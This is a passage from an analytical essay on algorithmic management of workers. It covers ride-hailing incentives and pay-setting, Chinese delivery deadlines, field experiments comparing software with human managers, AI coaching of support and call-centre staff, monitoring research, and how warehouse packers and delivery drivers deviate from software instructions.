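Bonuses for completing a set number of trips give drivers a stronger incentive to accept jobs as they near the target. Suppose a platform pays $60 extra for 40 trips between Monday and Thursday. For a driver who has done 37 by Thursday evening, each of the last three trips is worth an additional $20, and even a bad one is hard to turn down. A driver who has done only ten by then can ignore the bonus. Some bonuses require consecutive trips, so one refusal forfeits the whole amount.

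Platforms also control what drivers know when they decide. Uber's drivers used to accept most trips without seeing the destination or the fare, which kept them from turning down short or inconvenient ones. Gardner reports in *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room* that Uber and Lyft now show American drivers a flat payment and the drop-off point in advance, but not what the passenger will pay. Drivers who see the destination can refuse a trip more easily, so the platform has to offer a payment that someone will accept.

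Because platforms use ratings and acceptance rates, refusing one trip or displeasing one passenger has consequences beyond that trip. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Flexibility Trap*, the most serious consequence is deactivation, but platforms also use milder tools, such as badges, levels and priority access to customers in high demand.

These scores can change behavior without anyone threatening the driver. In ZNetwork's *High Score, Low Pay*, a driver recalls their rating dropping from 4.91 to 4.79 with no explanation. The score was an average of the last 100 reviews, so three one-star reviews in place of five-star ones could have caused the drop. The driver responded by giving as many rides as possible to push the bad reviews out of the average. Drivers also act on penalties that may not exist. One Uber driver in Britain told researchers that after turning down two jobs, it was natural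 to think, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" and that accepting the next one seemed safer.

Lindsey Cameron, a Wharton professor who studies ride-hailing drivers, estimates that a driver who completes a dozen rides in a typical shift interacts with the algorithm more than a hundred times. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?*, Cameron describes each interaction as a moment when the driver consents to the system. The choices are small but real, and they give drivers a sense of control. Some drivers follow the app's suggestions closely and others try to outwit it, but both groups tend to stay online, which is what the company wants. Cameron found that most drivers enjoy the work or at least prefer it to their alternatives, even though the job has serious structural problems.

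Changes in pay can have much larger effects than changes in matching, though on a different measure. In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers in some American markets at least 70 percent of what riders paid each week, after outside fees, and began showing them how each fare was divided. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, studied about 47 million rides in Los Angeles, which got the policy first, and two neighboring markets that got it three months later. They estimate that the policy increased drivers' weekly hours on Lyft by 8.6 to 33.3 percent, depending on the method. Drivers also completed more trips per hour.

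Preliminary results suggest that the effect was larger for drivers who also worked for other platforms, so some of the additional hours probably came from Lyft's competitors. A company can gain a lot by taking hours from competitors, but an adviser that already directed most of a country's workforce would have few competitors.

### Pay set trip by trip

Uber and Lyft used to pay American drivers by the mile and the minute, but both now largely use an undisclosed formula to set the payment for each trip. That formula may consider the driver as well as the trip. The law professor Veena Dubal argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that platforms use data on individual workers to pay them differently for the same work. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Uber denied personalizing drivers' fares.

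Gardner describes a small test of this by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, in which seven drivers sat in one room in California and compared offers. In about 45 minutes, Uber offered the same ride to more than one of them 46 times, and in 29 cases at least one driver got a lower offer. The average gap was 12 cents. In 15 minutes on Lyft, the offers differed for 31 of 32 rides, by an average of $1.54. For scale, *FairFare* (2025), which collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers, found average base pay of $13.60 per ride. The test shows that offers vary between drivers in the same place, but it doesn't show why, and the gaps on Uber were tiny.

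In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had used data protection law to get their records from Uber. In 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in Britain, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. The table compares drivers' earnings in the year before and the year after, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel.

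| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only pickups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Counting waiting time too | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Most of the decline therefore came from more time spent waiting. The figures imply that drivers spent about 60 percent of their time on pickups and trips before the change and 53 percent after it. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, but its median share rose to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber took more than half the fare. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

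The change also made some of the drivers' experience obsolete, because pay now followed a new pattern that they had to learn. A statistical model trained on one year's trips could usually predict the next year's pay quite well. The model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023, but the one trained on 2023 trips worked for 2024.

Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some of the claims were "totally false". According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company said drivers see their earnings before accepting a trip and that its average share had been stable for years. The average share that Binns and colleagues calculated was also stable. The drivers they studied were volunteers recruited through a campaigning organization, and the study couldn't separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes. Some drivers blamed an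 influx of new drivers, which could have lengthened waits under any pricing system.

Preliminary American results differ from the British ones on waiting time. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026) estimates the effects of Uber's move to algorithmic pay in 2022. Pay per trip fell and varied more between drivers, but drivers spent less time waiting. Pay per trip fell more for drivers who rarely rejected offers, as one would expect if the software had learned that they would accept less. In the British data, however, drivers whose hourly pay held up had slightly higher acceptance rates than those whose pay fell, so it's still unclear whether drivers earn more by being selective.

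### Delivery deadlines

Food-delivery platforms give couriers a time limit for each delivery. The courier chooses how to meet it, but a limit that is too short leaves little choice except to speed or run red lights. The limit depends heavily on the speed the software assumes, since a five-kilometer delivery takes 12 minutes at 25 kilometers per hour and 20 minutes at 15.

Some Chinese platforms used the higher figure until recently. China Daily reported that a national standard from December 2025 recommends that platforms assume a speed of no more than 15 kilometers per hour and allow for weather, road conditions, other orders on the same trip and buildings without elevators. The standard is voluntary, but the largest platforms said they would follow it. On August 13, 2026, after talks in Beijing reported by MLex, Meituan, JD and Alibaba's Taobao Flash agreed to further measures. One was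 to stop counting the time couriers spend at red lights, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). A courier who waits 45 seconds at each of four lights would gain three minutes.

The platforms have also changed how they treat late couriers. Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* reports that Meituan began replacing fines with a points system in Quanzhou in December 2024 and had extended it to 22 cities by the following August. *Food delivery platforms to abolish late-delivery fines* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar system tested by Meituan's competitor Eleme, in which late couriers lose points instead of money. One courier told China Daily, a state newspaper, that he used to carry up to 12 orders at a time and sometimes risked traffic violations to deliver them. By the spring of 2026, the limit was six or seven.

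### Command and incentive

Software can direct people by command or by incentive. A command specifies the next action, and workers who don't carry it out may lose their jobs. An incentive changes what a worker gains or loses by each choice but leaves the choice open. Amazon's scanner relies mainly on commands and Uber's surge map on incentives, but most systems mix the two. Amazon also uses incentives, such as the games on its workstations. The threat of deactivation makes accepting a trip more like obeying an order. A delivery deadline is a command about the result that leaves the method to the courier.

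A platform has to make a job worth more to the driver than anything else they could do with the next 20 minutes, including going home, whereas an employer who has already paid for an hour of work can choose the tasks at no extra charge. Refusals give the platform some information. If nine drivers in a row decline a pickup, either the pay is too low or something is wrong with the trip, though the software may not be able to distinguish the two.

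An adviser without an employer's authority would have to pay or persuade people to take every step. It could probably judge much better than Uber's software what each person would accept, which would lower the cost.

But dispatch works despite refusals because drivers are interchangeable. If three nearby drivers each have an independent 70 percent chance of accepting a ride, the chance that at least one accepts is 97 percent. If a job needs ten particular people and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, all ten agree only 35 percent of the time. The adviser could improve those odds by training substitutes or offering more money, but both would add to the cost.

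## How much more do people produce under algorithmic direction?

A few studies of warehouses, offices, taxis and call centers compare software with human managers or with workers who decide for themselves, which the dispatch tests at DiDi and Lyft did not do. Most found gains below 20 percent, and in one case the software lowered output. The reasons vary. Software can plan the work better or teach people to do it better, but it can also change output just by seeming fairer than a boss or by putting people under pressure.

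### The same lists from a machine or a person

In 2019 Alibaba let researchers run a 15-day field experiment in one of its Chinese warehouses. Half of the pickers scanned a barcode with a handheld device to get each list of items, which seemed to be chosen by an algorithm. The other half got each list from a human distributor. The same rule determined who got which list in both groups, and everyone picked the items in the same way. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) report in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* that the pickers who got their lists from the device were 15.56 to 17.86 percent more efficient, measured by the time they took relative to the number of items on a list. The lower figure adjusts for the workers' demographics, the time of day and the workload.

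Bai and colleagues attribute this gain to perceived fairness. Better planning can't explain it, because the machine's lists were no better. Pickers rated the machine's assignments as fairer than the distributor's by about one standard deviation, a large difference. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the gains were largest among the workers most sensitive to fairness. A picker who suspects the distributor of saving the easy lists for friends may see little reason to hurry, particularly on an hourly wage.

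The experiment had only 50 workers, although they completed nearly 4,500 lists. A second experiment with different pickers gave similar results, and the effect lasted beyond the first day, so novelty alone doesn't explain it. It is less clear whether the machine sped pickers up or the human distributor slowed them down, because both arrangements were new to them. Before the experiment, they took printed lists from a pile on a table. If the difference came mostly from the human distributor slowing pickers down, a warehouse that replaced its pile of paper with an algorithm would gain much less than 16 percent.

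### When the algorithm did worse than managers

Who gets which task matters more with legal cases than with Alibaba's picking lists, which were interchangeable. In 2023 Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, had a large backlog of cases against companies accused of breaking environmental rules. For each case, an analyst drafts the charges, then a report on the company's responsibility, and finally a decision. Team leaders normally decided who handled what. The agency built an algorithm to make those assignments instead, hoping to finish more cases, spread the work more evenly and keep cases from expiring.

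The algorithm solved a version of the knapsack problem, which asks how to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Here the bag was an analyst's working time. Suppose case i has value vᵢ and should take tᵢ days, analyst a has Cₐ days available, and xᵢₐ is 1 if analyst a gets case i and 0 otherwise. In simplified form, the problem is to

maximize Σᵢ Σₐ vᵢ xᵢₐ

subject to Σᵢ tᵢ xᵢₐ ≤ Cₐ for every analyst a, and Σₐ xᵢₐ ≤ 1 for every case i.

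The weakness is that tᵢ depends on how complex the case is but not on who handles it. Suppose an experienced analyst needs 10 days for a complex case and 4 for a simple one, while a newcomer needs 20 and 6. The averages are 15 and 5. There are two cases of each kind, all due in 25 days. The algorithm uses the averages, so it gives each analyst one complex and one simple case, for an estimated 20 days each. The experienced analyst finishes in 14 days, but the newcomer needs 26 and misses the deadline. A manager who knows both analysts gives the complex cases to the experienced one, who finishes in 20 days, and the simple ones to the newcomer, who finishes in 12. Based on the averages, the algorithm would estimate 30 days for the experienced analyst and 10 for the newcomer under that split.

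Something like this seems to have happened at OEFA. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment there with 1,405 cases, in which 56 randomly chosen analysts received the algorithm's lists and another 39 were assigned cases by managers. To keep the two groups' cases comparable, the agency first had the algorithm draw up lists for everyone. It then erased the lists meant for the managers' group and had the managers distribute those cases as they saw fit.

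By December 31, after about four months, the managers' group had completed 44.1 percent of its cases and the algorithm's group 37.8 percent. Adjusting for differences between the analysts and between the cases gives an estimated loss from using the algorithm of 5 percentage points, about an eighth of the overall completion rate of 40.4 percent. This estimate is fairly uncertain, because when the researchers randomly reshuffled the group labels 1,000 times, about 7 percent of the reshuffles gave a gap at least that large. Adjusting only for the economic sector gives a loss of 4.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

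Ferreira and Cermeño León blame the loss of soft information, meaning what managers knew from daily contact about who wrote well, who understood a particular industry and who was reliable under pressure. When managers assigned the cases, experienced analysts' cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than their colleagues' cases. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points. The algorithm's group also fell behind by more than 9 points on complex cases, but by less than 1 point on simple ones. That pattern fits the explanation but is only weakly significant, and another version of the analysis found no significant difference between complex and simple cases.

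An analyst's years of experience are also not strictly soft information, because the agency had them on file and a better algorithm could have used them. This one had little chance to, because the agency ran it in June 2023, before hiring about a third of the analysts, and drew up lists for people it could not yet name. The experiment therefore shows that a crude algorithm did worse than managers who knew their staff. An adviser would probably consult personnel files and question the managers, and the experiment gives little indication of how much of the managers' knowledge software could have obtained in either way.

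The comparison may also overstate how well managers normally assign cases. Because the algorithm handled some of the analysts, managers had fewer to think about and may have assigned cases more carefully than usual. The experiment did not test letting managers correct the algorithm's lists, which might have kept the benefits of both.

The algorithm spread work more evenly, but Ferreira and Cermeño León found no sign that this helped. The algorithm's effect was about the same in teams with uneven caseloads as in teams with similar ones. A fair-looking process seemed to raise output considerably at Alibaba, but any such benefit at OEFA was too small to make up for giving complex cases to the wrong people.

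In the second part of the experiment, spreadsheets showed suggested completion dates, which analysts could ignore, for a random selection of cases. Showing the dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, also with weak statistical support. Among cases that a manager had assigned to the same analyst, those with dates were about 5 points more likely to be finished on time than those without. The difference was close to zero for cases the algorithm had assigned.

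Part of this speedup may only reflect a change in order, since an analyst who does the dated cases first gets to the others later. When managers assigned the work, analysts with a larger share of dated cases finished more cases in total, but the managers may have given those cases to their better analysts. Neither the dates nor the algorithm had a detectable effect on the size of fines or on how often companies appealed, so there is no sign that working faster lowered quality.

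### Telling drivers where to go

Planning should help more when the software has information that the worker lacks. Software can learn from the records of hundreds of taxis, far more than a driver can see while looking for a passenger on one street. In December 2019 a technology company gave about 500 taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, free use of an app called AI Navi, which suggested the route with the best chance of finding a passenger. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) analyzed 62,309 searches by 520 drivers.

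Drivers' searches for passengers were longer with the app on, averaging 15.6 minutes compared with 11.7, because drivers tended to turn it on when business was slow. When the researchers compared each driver's searches with and without the app, allowing for the district, date and hour, they estimated that the app shortened searches by about 5 percent. Use of the app wasn't randomized, so drivers may have turned it on at moments that differed in ways the data didn't capture. However, a second method, which used the place where the last passenger got out to predict whether a driver would turn the app on, gave nearly the same result.

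Because searching took up 58 percent of working time, a 5 percent cut in search time allows only about 3 percent more rides. That may overstate the city's gain, since a driver who reaches a passenger first may be taking a fare from the next taxi. If every driver had the app, total output would rise only to the extent that shorter waits led more people to take taxis.

The gain went to the weaker drivers. Kanazawa and colleagues ranked drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in the two months before the trial. The app shortened searches by 7.4 percent for the bottom third and 6.1 percent for the middle third, but made practically no difference for the top third. The best drivers seem to have already known most of what the app could show them. They were not simply ignoring its suggestions, since the better half of drivers followed about 64 percent of the suggested routes and the other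 half 62 percent.

Drivers used the app on only 5 percent of searches, and 61 percent of drivers never turned it on. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that even a weaker driver might not notice a saving of about one minute per search. This is a problem for a system that can only make recommendations, because people may ignore good advice when the benefit is too small for them to see.

Comparisons between Uber and taxis give much larger numbers. Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, measured the share of working time or mileage that drivers spent with a passenger in the car. Drivers for UberX, the company's standard service, had a passenger about half of the time. For taxi drivers, the share ranged from 32 percent in Boston to nearly half in New York. UberX drivers' share of time with a passenger was 44 percent higher than taxi drivers' in Boston and 41 percent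 higher in San Francisco. Their share of mileage with a passenger was 58 percent higher in Los Angeles and 41 percent higher in Seattle. In New York, the difference was no more than about 5 percent. The average advantage for UberX across the five cities was 38 percent.

The software is only part of the explanation. Cramer and Krueger list three other likely causes. Uber had more drivers than any single taxi company, so an Uber driver was more likely to be near a passenger. Local rules often prevented taxis from picking up passengers outside their own area, so they drove back empty. Surge pricing and flexible hours also brought out more Uber drivers when demand was high. The study can't separate these causes. Its taxi figures mostly come from earlier years than its Uber figures. Uber supplied its own figures, and Krueger had previously co-written a paper that Uber commissioned.

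A simulation of New York taxis by Frechette, Lizzeri and Salz, which Cramer and Krueger cite, gives one clue to the software's share. In the simulation, search time fell by 9.3 percent when every driver knew where the closest passenger was. Taxis are unusually easy to hail on New York's crowded streets, so matching software probably helps more in cities where they are harder to hail. Many of the taxis that Uber competed with elsewhere still relied on two-way radio, a technology from the 1940s, which left much more room for improvement than DiDi's already good dispatch software did.

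### Teaching people to do the job better

The largest study of AI coaching, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The agents answered customers' questions by text chat while a program read each conversation and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the program gradually, which let the researchers compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't have it yet. The program raised the number of problems that agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average.

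Less skilled agents improved by 30 percent. *The Economics of Generative AI*, an earlier NBER summary of the work, puts the gain for the lowest fifth at up to 35 percent. An agent with two months' experience did as well with the program as one with more than six months' experience did without it. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations declined a little.

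This pattern suggests that the program mainly passed on the methods of good agents. It had learned from millions of successful and unsuccessful conversations, and after its introduction the weaker agents began to write more like the stronger ones. Agents also kept some of their productivity gain during outages, when no suggestions appeared, especially if they had followed the program's suggestions closely. If they had only been pasting its replies, the gain should have disappeared.

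The program helped most with moderately rare problems. Agents could already handle the common ones, and the program had too few examples of very rare ones to learn from and sometimes made no suggestion. The best agents followed the suggestions more and more, although this slightly worsened their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that future versions of the program may therefore have fewer original solutions to learn from.

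The company did not randomly choose who got the program first, so this evidence is a little weaker than evidence from a field experiment. The program also used GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is far less capable than current ones. The best agents might learn something from a newer model too.

An Asian lender ran a randomized test of AI coaching with 265 new call center employees, who phoned people behind on their loans. Each employee made 100 calls a day to a random list of borrowers. The next day, they received an email that quoted their mistakes in five of those calls and suggested better wording. An AI system wrote the feedback for about half of the employees, and one of six experienced managers wrote it for the rest. The email named either the AI or a manager as the author, but the company randomized this label separately, so it was wrong for half of the employees.

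Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, compared how much money the four groups collected over a month. Employees who got the AI's feedback collected 12.9 percent more than those who got the managers' feedback. But employees who believed their feedback came from an AI collected 5.4 percent less than those who believed it came from a manager. Employees therefore collected the most when they got the AI's feedback but were told it came from a manager. Those who knew their feedback came from an AI collected less, but their 11,212 a day in the local currency was still 6.9 percent more than the 10,489 collected by those who knew theirs came from a manager.

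The AI's emails identified about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and the AI made more suggestions for correcting each mistake. Employees who got its feedback also eliminated more of their mistakes by the fourth week. That last comparison somewhat favors the AI, because a coach who finds more mistakes at the start leaves more to eliminate. Comparing the money collected avoids this bias. The experiment may have understated what the AI could do, because the AI reviewed only five calls per employee per day to match the managers, when it could have reviewed all 100.

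In a survey, employees who thought they had an AI coach reported less trust in the feedback and more fear of losing their jobs to AI. The loss from disclosure was smaller among those who had been at the company longer. But everyone in the experiment was still on probation, with one to seven months on the job, so the result is weak evidence about how veterans would react.

At Alibaba, people worked faster when they thought a machine was in charge, but at the lender they did worse. The tasks may explain the difference. Pickers who are given similar lists mainly want the lists assigned impartially, and a machine has no reason to play favorites. A machine that criticizes an employee's calls is judging that employee, who may also see it as a step toward being replaced. An adviser would both assign work and judge it, and if it directed a whole workforce, it would be hard to pass off as a human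 manager. Some of its gains would therefore depend on how people felt about taking orders from a machine.

### Watching people more closely

All of these systems also record what workers do, but research has found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined studies that compared monitored and unmonitored workers or measured how closely an employer monitored them. Across 32 samples, the correlation was −0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that performance rises exactly in step with monitoring.

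To compare this with the other studies, suppose that half of a workforce is monitored and that one standard deviation of output is 20 percent of the average. A correlation of 0.03, the top of the range, would then mean that monitored workers produced only about 1 percent more than unmonitored ones. Studies in real workplaces found a slightly higher correlation (0.04) than laboratory studies. The top of their range was 0.11, which would mean about 4 percent more output in the same example. Adding performance targets made no difference to performance. Studies in which the system gave workers feedback found a small positive correlation of 0.05, which could still be due to chance.

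Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress, slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more counterproductive behavior, such as loafing or wasting the employer's resources. Workers who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may respond by doing less where they aren't monitored.

These averages don't show whether pressure works in a place like an Amazon warehouse. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues reviewed date from 2009 or earlier, and one had students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Few, if any, could reproduce a scanner that tracks every item and can get a worker fired. An earlier meta-analysis by Backhaus (2019) also found a positive relationship between monitoring and performance. Amazon presumably believes that its targets and warnings make people faster, and it may be right, but none of the studies here tests this by comparing similar workers with and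 without the threat of dismissal.

### How the gains compare

The table compares the main results. Where a study measured something other than output, the figure in parentheses is the approximate equivalent change in output.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Lists from a machine or a person, 50 pickers | 16–18% more efficient picking | Perceived fairness |
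| Ferreira and Cermeño León | Cases assigned by algorithm or managers, 95 analysts | 5 points fewer completed on time (−12%) | Worse matching of cases to people |
| Ferreira and Cermeño León | Cases with or without suggested dates | 4 points more completed on time (+11%) | Planning |
| Kanazawa and colleagues | Route suggestions on or off, 520 taxi drivers | 5% less search time (+3% rides) | Planning |
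| Cramer and Krueger | UberX or taxis, five cities | 38% higher share of time or miles with a passenger | Planning, scale, regulation and pricing |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | AI suggestions or none, 5,172 support agents | 15% more problems resolved per hour | Coaching |
| Tong and colleagues | Feedback by AI or managers, 265 debt collectors | 12.9% more money collected, or 6.9% if everyone knows the source | Coaching |
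| Siegel and colleagues | More or less monitoring, 32 samples | Correlation of −0.01 with performance | Pressure |

The largest advantage in these studies was 38 percent, in the Uber comparison, and software accounted for only part of it.

Research on generative AI points to a similar range. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments and found productivity gains of about 20 to 60 percent in controlled settings and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the gains in messier work are less certain. In many of the experiments, the AI also did part of the work, such as drafting a text. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023) in which programmers finished a coding task twice as fast with an AI tool that suggested code. An AI adviser could contribute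 to desk work in the same way, since its answer may be most of the job, but it couldn't do physical work such as loading a truck.

The largest proportional increases in physical output elsewhere have other explanations. By Taylor's account, Schmidt loaded nearly four times as much pig iron, but he was also paid more. Amazon's increase came with robots that replaced the picker's walking. Grouping orders also raises output a great deal, but large warehouses did this long before these experiments. The studies measure what a new system adds to a workplace that is already fairly well organized, and some of that workplace's earlier gains also came from planning.

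Beginners and weaker workers gained the most from coaching and from the taxi app. This limits how much a company can gain from software that spreads its best workers' methods. If the average support agent resolves 2 problems an hour and the best ones resolve 2.5, bringing everyone up to 2.5 adds 25 percent. To go further, the software would have to find methods that none of the workers use. We can't tell from the pig iron case or the software in these studies how many such methods exist.

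Of the four possible sources, coaching has the strongest support. A large study and a randomized one both found gains of roughly 13 to 15 percent, before any loss from disclosure. The gain from perceived fairness was at least as large at Alibaba, but the evidence comes from small experiments in one kind of job. Workers there responded to who seemed to be assigning the lists, so the gain doesn't require a sophisticated algorithm, and a better one might not increase it. The effect of planning ranged from a modest benefit to a loss, depending on whether the software or the people on site knew more. Pressure had almost no effect on average, but the studies hardly cover its harshest forms.

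Adding these percentages together would be a mistake. A picker who already works faster because the system seems fair may have less to gain from coaching, and an employer who adds strict monitoring could lose some of the goodwill that fairness created. The Alibaba, Yokohama and debt-collection results come from only 15 days to a month of work, so those gains may not last.

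## How often are the instructions wrong, and how often do workers get them wrong?

A picker sent to the right shelf for a phone charger may still grab the wrong charger, which is a mistake in carrying out a correct instruction. If the charger is actually on the next shelf, a picker who follows the scanner is obeying a wrong instruction. A picker who remembers seeing the charger on that next shelf and goes there instead is usefully deviating from the instruction.

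All of these affect output, but they need different remedies. A second scan can catch the wrong charger, but correcting the shelf number requires better information.

### Mistakes in carrying out correct instructions

Pickers make few mistakes, and they seem to make fewer when a device guides them. A guide on the trade site boxic24 puts the error rate at 1 to 3 percent with paper lists and often 0.1 to 0.3 percent with voice systems. At those rates, a picker who handles 2,000 items in a shift would make 20 to 60 mistakes with paper and two to six with voice. Another boxic24 guide puts the rate at less than 0.4 percent with shelves that light up and 0.5 to 2 percent with paper. These figures are rules of thumb, not results from a test under known conditions, and the two guides give different ranges for paper.

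Controlled comparisons tend to be small. In one, eight students picked items using a paper list, lights, a screen on the cart and a head-mounted display, and made the most errors with paper. In another, 16 people used either paper or a helmet that projected the instructions onto their surroundings. The helmet reduced mental effort but made no difference to errors.

Such small tests can't reveal much about rare mistakes. If each of 16 people picks 100 items, an error rate of 1 percent produces about 16 mistakes, and a rate of 0.3 percent produces about five. One or two careless participants could hide that difference. A short test also leaves out the fatigue of a ten-hour shift.

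According to boxic24, much of the improvement with voice seems to come from the spoken codes that confirm each pick. However, a picker who reads the right code can still take two chargers instead of one. Where a camera can see the result, these mistakes would probably be the easiest for the adviser to handle, because correcting one before the item reached the tote would take only a few seconds.

### Wrong instructions that people obey

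People may follow an instruction they know is wrong if correcting it could get them into trouble. The delivery company UPS uses software called ORION to set the order of each driver's stops. *Meet ORION* (2014), a notice from TDU, a reform group within the drivers' union, lists early faults that drivers reported, including instructions to deliver on both sides of divided roads they couldn't cross or to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. TDU advised drivers to report senseless instructions to management, then "work as directed" and keep a record of who gave the order.

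According to TDU, UPS wanted drivers to follow the planned order at least 85 percent of the time and called those who fell short into the office. Obeying a bad instruction wasted the company's time, but a driver who corrected it might have to defend the decision. TDU was campaigning against UPS's monitoring of drivers, and it expected UPS to fix some of these faults.

In the spring of 2019, Amazon executives told managers at the Kent warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, a program that moved workers between tasks and updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it, but the company mostly discouraged this. The former head of the shipping department told BloombergQuint that the early message was to "let the train run into the wall" so that the developers could learn from its mistakes. AutoFlow at first overreacted to small changes in demand, sending workers to new stations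 and then back a couple of hours later. It improved, but the warehouse wasted time in the process.

A more capable system can also give bad advice if its information is out of date. In March 2026, Amazon attributed one of a series of incidents affecting its retail website to an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026). An engineer reading the wiki page directly might have noticed its date, but may have had less reason to doubt the agent's answer. An AI adviser could ask someone to check its information before giving a risky instruction.

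These cases don't show how often people obey faulty instructions. The study of customer-support agents comes closer, since the best agents increasingly followed the program's suggestions even though this slightly worsened their work. But people don't always accept what software recommends. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) describes experiments by Balakrishnan and others in which people averaged the algorithm's prediction with their own, which made their predictions less accurate. Someone who does this accepts part of a bad recommendation and rejects part of a good one. The paper also cites Dietvorst and others, who found that people rely less on an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes.

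An employer could measure obedience directly by inserting harmless wrong instructions at random among correct ones and counting how many workers followed them. The result would probably depend on how easily workers could recognize the errors and what happened to those who spoke up.

### Packers who choose a bigger box

The best evidence on deviations comes from Alibaba's warehouses, where software specifies the box for each order, the items that go in it and the sequence for packing them. The software is designed to leave as little empty space as possible. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, according to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They typically switched to a bigger box, and the deviations slowed packing overall.

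Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers depart from the instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something the software doesn't and has a better solution. For example, the database might list a teapot's dimensions without the spout, so the recommended box is too small. In a "complexity deviation", the recommended packing is possible, but the packer can't manage it or decides it isn't worth the trouble. Six oddly shaped items may fit into a small box in only one arrangement, and a packer who doesn't find it quickly will use a larger box.

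Correct dimensions would solve the teapot problem, but packers need an easier instruction for the six items. Sun and colleagues therefore used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a bigger box. For these "targeted" packages, which were likely to confuse packers, the new algorithm recommended a larger box from the start (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*).

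Bigger boxes cost more, so recommending them for every package would be wasteful. In simplified form, suppose the bigger box costs m more than the smaller one, and a packer who tries the smaller box and gives up wastes labor worth d. If p is the chance of giving up, recommending the smaller box adds p(m + d) to the expected cost. Recommending the bigger one adds m. The bigger box is the better recommendation when

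p > m / (m + d).

If m is 2 cents and d is 8 cents, the threshold is 20 percent. The software should then recommend the smaller box for a package with a 6 percent chance of a switch and the bigger one for a package with a 30 percent chance.

Sun and colleagues report that Alibaba tested the new algorithm in a field experiment from August 27 to September 9, 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. The company randomly assigned each order to the new algorithm or the old one. Packers moved 29.5 percent of targeted packages to a bigger box under the old algorithm and 23.8 percent under the new one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5 percent. Miller reports that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the savings from fewer delays exceed the cost of the extra cardboard.

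Switching fell partly because a packer who already has a bigger box has less reason to look for one, so the time saved is better evidence that the redesign worked. But that figure covers only the targeted packages. The saving across the whole warehouse was smaller, and most of the switching continued.

The new instructions left more empty space in the boxes, but packers carried them out faster. A superhuman adviser would face the same trade-off, since the best plan for perfectly skilled and patient workers may be a poor one for the people it has. It could also judge what each person could manage, and give the boxes that need tight packing to people who are good at it.

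### Drivers who leave the planned route

Delivery drivers depart from their plans much more often than packers do. In a 2018 student project at MIT, Li and Phillips compared planned and actual routes for 55,525 delivery runs by a soft-drink company in the United States and Mexico. Drivers changed the order of stops on 75 percent of them. Routes averaged 13.5 stops, and a single change was enough for a route to count, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 5.8 percent at Alibaba.

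The changes lengthened the altered routes by an average of 2.6 percent, measured in straight lines between stops. The increase was 1.7 percent in the United States and 12.1 percent in Mexico. Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations added no economic value. But they measured only distance, and a slightly longer route can save time if it avoids traffic or reaches a shop before the lunchtime rush.

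A much larger dataset suggests that drivers plan routes badly on their own. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul analyzed 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai and calculated the fastest route for each courier. The routes couriers chose had predicted travel times 54 percent longer than the fastest ones at the median and 91 percent longer on average. Actual travel times exceeded the predictions by a similar amount, so the couriers didn't seem to have found shortcuts the model had missed. Inexperienced couriers lost the most time.

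The main reason seems to be that couriers like to go to the nearest stop. Suppose a courier has stops 2 minutes east, 8 minutes east and 3 minutes west on the same road. Going to the nearest remaining stop each time takes 2 + 5 + 11 = 18 minutes, while going west first takes 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 minutes. Couriers' preference for the nearest stop was stronger in rush hour and when they had many packages left. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul note a similar habit among radiologists, who departed from their assigned order to do quick cases first and became less productive.

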